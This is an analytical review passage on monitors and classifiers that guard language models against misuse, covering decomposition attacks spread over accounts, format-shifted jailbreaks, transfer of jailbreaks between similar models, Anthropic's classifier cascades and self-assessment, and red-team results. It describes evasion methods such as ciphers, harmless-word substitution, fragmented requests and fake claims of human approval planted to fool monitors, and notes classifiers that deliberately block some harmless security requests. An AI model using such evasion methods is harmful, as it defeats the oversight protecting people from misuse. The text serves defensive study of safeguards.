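Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues reduced the computation needed by keeping only the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's history and having a second model judge them together in one additional call. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this record raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller Llama-Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the judge's ability still mattered. The method also works better than a record of the most recent prompts, which an attacker can fill with harmless questions, but enough harmless questions still produced many false positives.

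An attacker can also spread the requests over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor for this case in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. It scores each request, groups it with similar requests from other accounts, and sends a group to a language model only when enough suspicion has built up. About 99% of requests are therefore delayed by almost nothing. In simulated traffic, the researchers counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests.

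| What the record covers | Attacks caught without the record | Attacks caught with the record | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 78% | 96% | up to 10% |
| Many accounts, 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one | 75% | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| Many accounts, 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one | 55% | 66% | 1.5% |

The first row comes from Pramod and colleagues and the others from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues. Records help in every case. But even the lowest false positive rate in the table is about 30 times the share of live traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged. The advantage of having records also shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack.

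A monitor with a record also has to act at the right time. Flagging the first question about carpets would interrupt many innocent visitors, but waiting until the chatbot has answered the question about clocks would be too late. Pramod and colleagues therefore marked a window in each harmful conversation, from the target's first harmful step to the completion of the task. The monitor that caught 96% of the attacks placed its first flag inside the window only 17% of the time, and the highest rate for any monitor was 50%. Nearly all the other flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves.

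### Attackers whose requests nobody can link

Records work only if the service can tell which requests belong together. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tries to do this without any information about users. One small network learns to place parts of the same malicious task close together, and a second checks that the requests aren't merely about similar topics. Each network processes a request only once. The system caught more than 76% of malicious tasks with a false positive rate below 0.2%.

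*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, shows how much this depends on the harmless traffic. In it, an attacker sends each request from a fresh identity and combines the answers elsewhere. The defender has unlimited computing power, the full history of requests and exact knowledge of what each request provides, but still can't tell whether the person who asked about carpets and the person who asked about clocks will share their answers, because the service receives the same messages either way.

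They then calculate the best possible defence. Suppose that, for each attacker, four ordinary visitors ask about carpets and ten ask about clocks. The museum can stop the attack by refusing either question, and refusing the carpet question inconveniences fewer people. If it refuses that question with probability *r*, it stops the attack with probability *r* but also turns away 4*r* ordinary visitors on average. In general, when each attacker tries once, the lowest achievable success rate for the attacker is

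max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*),

where *B* is the average number of harmless requests that the defender is willing to block. *D* is the number of harmless requests for the least requested piece of a task, added up over all the tasks that need protection. If the museum accepts one wrong refusal per attack, *B* is 1 and *D* is 4, so the attacker succeeds at least 75% of the time.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues built a test from 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. *D* was 1,998, so stopping every attack would require blocking about 17.5% of the harmless requests. If false positives are limited to 1%, their formulas give the attacker a success rate on the least protected task of at least 94% with one attempt and 99% with five. None of the ten policies they tested, including the public version of *TwinGate*, stopped the attacks within their limits on false positives.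 This test was harder than the original one because the harmless users wanted exactly what the attacker wanted.

The result depends on attackers and ordinary users looking alike. If ordinary users return through recognisable accounts while the attacker always appears as a new user, the service can restrict new users with little effect on anyone else. Checking identities or charging for new accounts would help for the same reason, though both make the service less private or less open. A monitor with better comprehension would not help, because the defender in the proof already understands every request perfectly.

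### One request, two purposes

Even a single request can leave its purpose unclear. One visitor might ask the museum's chatbot which morning is emptiest because their child dislikes crowds. Another might ask because they want to break the museum's rules by climbing on a statue for a photograph while nobody is watching. The question means the same thing in both cases, so a perfect translation or summary of it would not reveal the purpose.

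Bayes' rule shows what the monitor can infer about the visitor's purpose:

odds of a forbidden purpose after reading = odds before reading × *P*(question | forbidden purpose) / *P*(question | ordinary purpose).

If both kinds of visitor are equally likely to ask the question in these words, the fraction is 1 and reading the question gives the monitor no evidence about which kind is asking. If one in 1,000 visitors who ask it plans to climb on a statue, a monitor that refused the question would turn away 999 innocent people for each climber it stopped.

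More computation can't solve this, because the service calculates classifier scores, draft answers and activations from the request, and none of them can contain information about the visitor that the request lacks. In Ball and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the harm is in the text of the encrypted response, but no efficient filter can detect it. If asked about their purpose, the visitor can lie.

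A developer can avoid the problem by using rules that ignore purpose, such as a ban on giving anyone a recipe for mustard gas. Such rules work best when few people have a good reason to ask. For other requests, the system needs information from outside the text, such as whether the user has permission. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls of this kind, which treat some users and sources as trustworthy and limit what the others can do.

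### The same meaning in another format

Sometimes the text contains enough information to judge it, but a model judges it differently when the format changes. Broomfield and colleagues say that safety generalises over structure if a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to every input with the same meaning. They tested this with harmful instructions in several formats. On average, attacks in a single message succeeded 21% of the time, and the same attacks spread over several messages succeeded 24% of the time.

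The similar averages hide large differences. When they asked a preview version of GPT-4 to answer in Welsh, attacks in one message succeeded 58% of the time, but attacks over several messages only 4%. For Claude 3 Opus, 42% of the successful attacks worked only over several messages, and 8% only in one. Instructions in images produced these success rates:

| Model | Plain text | Text in one image | Text split over several images |
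|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

These models date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. But no format was the most dangerous for every model, so a developer can't assume that a model made safe in one format is safe in the others. An earlier abstract by Broomfield and colleagues compares the problem to computer programs that play Go far better than people but still lose to "cyclic attacks", in which the program misjudges a circular group of stones. Being very good at a task doesn't guarantee that a model will apply that skill to every input.

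Some differences reflect a failure to read the instructions rather than a failure of judgement. The models understood 3% of Welsh or Tamil instructions in images, compared with 45% of those in ordinary text. Attacks with images also succeeded less often in these languages than in English (9% versus 22%), as one would expect if a target has to read an attack before acting on it.

Research on model internals suggests how a model can understand a request and still respond badly. *HARC* (2026) identifies one direction in a model's activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. The two directions diverge in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so an input might activate the harmfulness direction without the refusal one. *HARC* hypothesises that some jailbreaks exploit this gap. That would fit Mariaccia and colleagues' finding that models often answer requests they classify as harmful.

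Broomfield and colleagues' remedy uses the target's own ability to read. A copy of the target first rewrites the input as a plain English instruction, without answering it. If the target refuses the rewrite, the system refuses the original too. With GPT-4o, this reduced the success rate of the two strongest image attacks from 44% to 6%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. NeMo, a widely used filter that they tested for comparison, reduced the attacks' success rate to 7% but refused 42% of harmless requests.

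This is good evidence for the comprehensibility argument. The same model that fell for the original attacks could usually restate them clearly and then refuse them, so it had been able to read them. The developer only had to separate reading from responding. However, rewriting can't reveal a purpose that isn't in the text, and it would discard the style that makes some prompt injections work.

### Monitors that share the target's weaknesses

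A monitor that reads an attack is also exposed to it. The text that persuades the target to comply might also persuade the monitor to approve. This seems most likely when the monitor and the target are similar.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 models. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others with the most similar activations. If *G* is the set of neighbouring pairs in one model and *G*′ the set in the other, their similarity is

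|*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|,

which is the number of pairs the two sets share, divided by the number in either set. It is 1 if the models agree on every neighbour and 0 if they agree on none.

A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. Some dissimilar models also shared weaknesses, but no highly similar pair had low transfer. Angell and colleagues then trained models to imitate another model's answers to harmless prompts, which made the models more similar and jailbreaks transfer better between them. So similarity seems to be a cause of shared weaknesses.

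A copy of the target is best at reading codes and habits specific to the target, but it is also likely to have the same weaknesses. Suppose that 20% of attacks would fool the target and 20% would fool the monitor. Only 4% of attacks fool both if the two fail independently, but 20% do if they fail on the same attacks. Training a small monitor to imitate the target is a natural way to make a substitute that takes less compute than a copy, but it may make the two more likely to fail on the same attacks.

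But the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens to monitors. Angell and colleagues tested whether the same prompt made both models answer a harmful request, whereas a monitor only has to judge the request. *THRD* (2026), a proposal for defending models over long conversations, relies on earlier evidence that models identify harmful content better when evaluating text than when writing it.

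A monitor also doesn't have to obey the text it reads, but attackers can try to make it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had six people attack their monitor for two months with full access to its workings. Some of the attackers planted fake approvals and classifier results in their messages to mislead the monitor. It caught 528 of the 644 sessions in which they tried this, or 82%. The 18% it missed leaves a substantial gap for an attacker who can keep trying.

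A monitor's accuracy depends heavily on what the developer asks it to judge. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on conversations in which the target had received a planted instruction. The target followed the instruction in the harmful cases and refused in the harmless ones. A monitor that rated the content of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing, because the instruction was present in both kinds of conversation. The same model had an AUC of 0.985 when it rated only what the target did. It had the whole conversation each time, so the improvement came from the change in the question, not from a change in what it could read.

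The developer can also train the monitor differently from the target. Both could start from the same base model, so that they read equally well, and then learn different tasks. How far this would remove shared weaknesses is uncertain. Angell and colleagues suspect that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, as well as gaps in safety training. If so, the monitor and target might still share those flaws after different training.

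Another option is to use two monitors. A copy of the target restates the message in plain language, and a model from another developer judges both the restatement and the original. An attacker then has to mislead either the copy about what the message says or the other model about whether it is harmful. This requires two more models, and the second can judge a coded request only as well as the first has translated it.

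## How do deployed safeguards try to match the model?

Anthropic has published results for several generations of the monitors that guard its Claude models, including attacks that got past them. These results are a useful test of the comprehensibility argument because most improvements gave the monitor something the target already had: the whole conversation, the result of decoding it, and finally the target's own ability to judge.

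### The 2025 classifiers

The original Constitutional Classifiers were an input filter and an output filter. Anthropic trained them on artificial conversations that Claude helped write from a list of rules about what to allow. The developers translated some of the conversations into other languages and reworded some to resemble known jailbreaks, so that the filters would learn to recognise harmful content in many forms.

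For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic tested 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the paper's filters and 4.4% with them. The filters increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

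People who can adapt their attacks are a harder test than a fixed set of prompts. In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude online for a week and challenged the public to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all the questions, and that another had come close. The most successful methods included writing answers in ciphers to get them past the output filter and replacing harmful words with harmless ones.

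The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though it could normally update them once attacks began to succeed. But a real attacker can take longer than a week.

### Judging the answer with the question

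The innocuous words got past the output filter because it received the answer without the conversation that gave the words their meaning, like a monitor that receives only "blue". The input filter had the conversation but had to predict how the target would answer. Neither filter had the whole exchange, which broke the premise that the monitor has the same input as the target.

These disguises also make the target model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

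Their remedy was the exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the conversation. Their ordinary input filter worked well in this role without special training, which suggests that the older system lacked access to the conversation rather than the ability to interpret it. But the new classifier was also larger than the output filter it replaced, which may explain part of the improvement.

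Cunningham and colleagues then paid people to attack this system and two later ones. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute, relative to the older filters | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
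| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities between them in 993,000 attempts. At the older system's rate they would have had about 19, so reading the whole exchange seems to help. The numbers are too small to rank the three newer systems, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the rewards between tests.

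Anthropic, in its summary of the paper, describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop just under a third.

### What a cascade costs

An exchange classifier that reads everything is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper monitor in front of it. Suppose the museum's service handles a million messages a day. A good monitor costs $10 per 1,000 messages, and a cheap one costs $1 per 1,000 and flags 5% of what it reads. Running the good monitor on everything would cost $10,000 a day. In a cascade, the cheap monitor costs $1,000 and the good one reads only the 50,000 flagged messages, for $500, so the total is $1,500. In general, the cost per message is

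*c* + *f* × *k*,

where *c* is the cost of the cheap check, *k* the cost of the good one, and *f* the share of messages that the cheap check flags.

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and flagged about 10% of traffic. The formula gives a total of 0.43*k*, of which the first classifier accounts for 77%, so flagging fewer messages would have saved little. They replaced the first classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute and flagged 5.5% of traffic. This reduces the total to about 0.055*k*, an eighth of the earlier figure, which agrees with the saving they report. The final system needs about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, partly because of newer models and more efficient software. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

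The cascade saves compute but catches fewer attacks than running the stronger monitor on everything, because the stronger monitor never checks attacks that the first one misses. If the first monitor flags 98% of attacks and the stronger one catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%.

### Reading what the target has decoded

Because the probe uses the target's activations, it needs little compute to come close to meeting the third premise, that the monitor decodes as well as the target.

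Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations with the museum's chatbot begin with the same harmless remarks, and only one goes on to reveal where the prize is. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token by

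*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*ₛ),

where *z*ₜ is the probe's averaged score at token *t* before it becomes a probability, and the sum runs over all the tokens *s*. If two tokens score −3 and a third scores 2, the third gets 98.7% of the weight. The probe can therefore treat the beginning as harmless without a penalty, but pays heavily for a confident false alarm.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small classifier from the first cascade and almost as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Because the probe also made different mistakes from the other classifiers, the final system combines its score with the Haiku classifier's for any exchange the probe flags, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the Haiku classifier at 0.45.

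The later trial is more informative than those 7,000 attacks, which were not aimed at the probe. In an estimated 1,736 hours, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the complete system and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The trial is consistent with this but doesn't isolate the probe's contribution. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

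### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages: a fast classifier decides whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject such as biology, and a monitor that uses more compute judges only the conversations the classifier flags. A topic is usually easier to recognise than a jailbreak, but a well-disguised jailbreak could hide its topic too.

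*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes a Google DeepMind cascade that starts with a probe. The probe monitors only inputs and reads one middle layer of the network, whereas Anthropic's reads every layer. DeepMind's probe looks for help with cyberattacks, which is harder to judge than help with weapons of mass destruction. Existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method tested.

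### A model that assesses its own conversations

A newer method, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a matched monitor because Claude itself assesses each conversation. Right after Claude responds, software adds a short instruction to the conversation, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused.

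The target model acts as its own judge, so the judge has the same weights and context as the target. If a visitor taught the museum's chatbot a code twenty messages ago, the lesson is still in its context when it assesses the conversation. The method also takes little extra compute, because the model keeps the intermediate results of its reading in memory and only has to process the new instruction and write a few more tokens.

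On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so an attack that neither detected would not count as a miss.

*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a secondary account on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that the additional compute is below 2%. Across four models of different sizes, the share of violations caught at the same false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, the model still caught nearly as many cases of each. Both results suggest that the model uses its general understanding instead of matching known patterns. However, it learned from assessments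 by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may share that model's blind spots.

According to Phoenix, Anthropic's system groups self-assessment flags by customer every night, and staff review accounts with several serious flags in a day. Self-assessment isn't used to block responses because its false positive rate of 1% is at least 20 times the cascade's, so blocking would interrupt many more honest users. Attackers could also learn from blocks which attempts failed and adjust the next one.

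Grouping makes a high false positive rate easier to tolerate. If a customer has 20 harmless conversations in a day and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is about one in 1,000. A customer with 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly get more than three. In practice the flags aren't independent, since someone who works on a sensitive subject may set them off repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. But it acts too late to prevent the first harm, because the museum reviews the conversation after the visitor has learned where the prize is.

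### If the attack has also swayed the judge

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on the same weights to judge an attack that has just succeeded against them. A small separate monitor may understand less, but it hasn't spent the conversation playing the role the attacker assigned to the target.

Phoenix reports that when Anthropic tried using self-assessment to block attacks in real time, their success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, so about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked still did. Phoenix attributes this to attackers trying again after each block, but some of the attacks may also have swayed the judge. The 78% detection rate doesn't show whether they did, because it includes conversations in which Claude refused and so was never persuaded.

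Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answer requests they can identify as harmful. This gives some reason for optimism, because a model that has complied may still give an honest assessment when asked whether the request was harmful. O'Shei expects developers to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that a model's reasoning can't override, and Anthropic has kept its separate classifiers.

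### What government testers found

Monitors that are separate from the model can also be misled. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Their testers got past early classifiers by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the material. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers and character substitutions, and split them into fragments that looked harmless.

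Anthropic fixed the vulnerability to false statements and improved the detection of coded requests. One universal jailbreak encoded whole exchanges in a way the classifiers missed, so the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking just that attack. The announcement doesn't describe the new structure, but the exchange classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues published four months later address the same weakness.

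Anthropic says its classifiers can now recognise disguised content in any encoding, but no set of tests could establish that, since users can always invent new codes. The testers had more help than an ordinary attacker would, including unguarded models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores, so their success doesn't show how easily an outsider could do the same.

A monitor also has to be running to catch an attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and logging of flagged messages. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, and staff who read the 62 unexplained high-risk cases found no clearly concerning misuse.

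### Safeguards in late 2026

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the UK institute's testers had jailbroken every model they had tried, but that some models now took much longer. One took about 10 minutes, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Even on a single model, jailbreaks took about five hours for requests related to biological weapons but 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

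Davies attributed the progress to developers' investment in safeguards such as separate classifiers, rather than to more intelligent models. In a competition the institute helped run, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. A target model that can understand a request evidently won't necessarily refuse it, so the comprehensibility argument depends on a monitor.

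More recent tests also show large differences between developers. In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had held, while testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Such tests depend on access to the models. In September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model to the UK institute.

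Strong safeguards can inconvenience honest users. According to Anthropic's description of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests because a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this safety margin larger than for earlier models. It also blocks some routine security work until it can better verify who is asking, since a defender and an attacker can make the same request.

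In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause fits Wei and colleagues' view that safeguards have to keep pace with the model they protect, but it doesn't show that the classifiers had trouble reading attacks. A more capable model can do more damage with each attack that gets through, so a rate of missed attacks that was once acceptable may no longer be.
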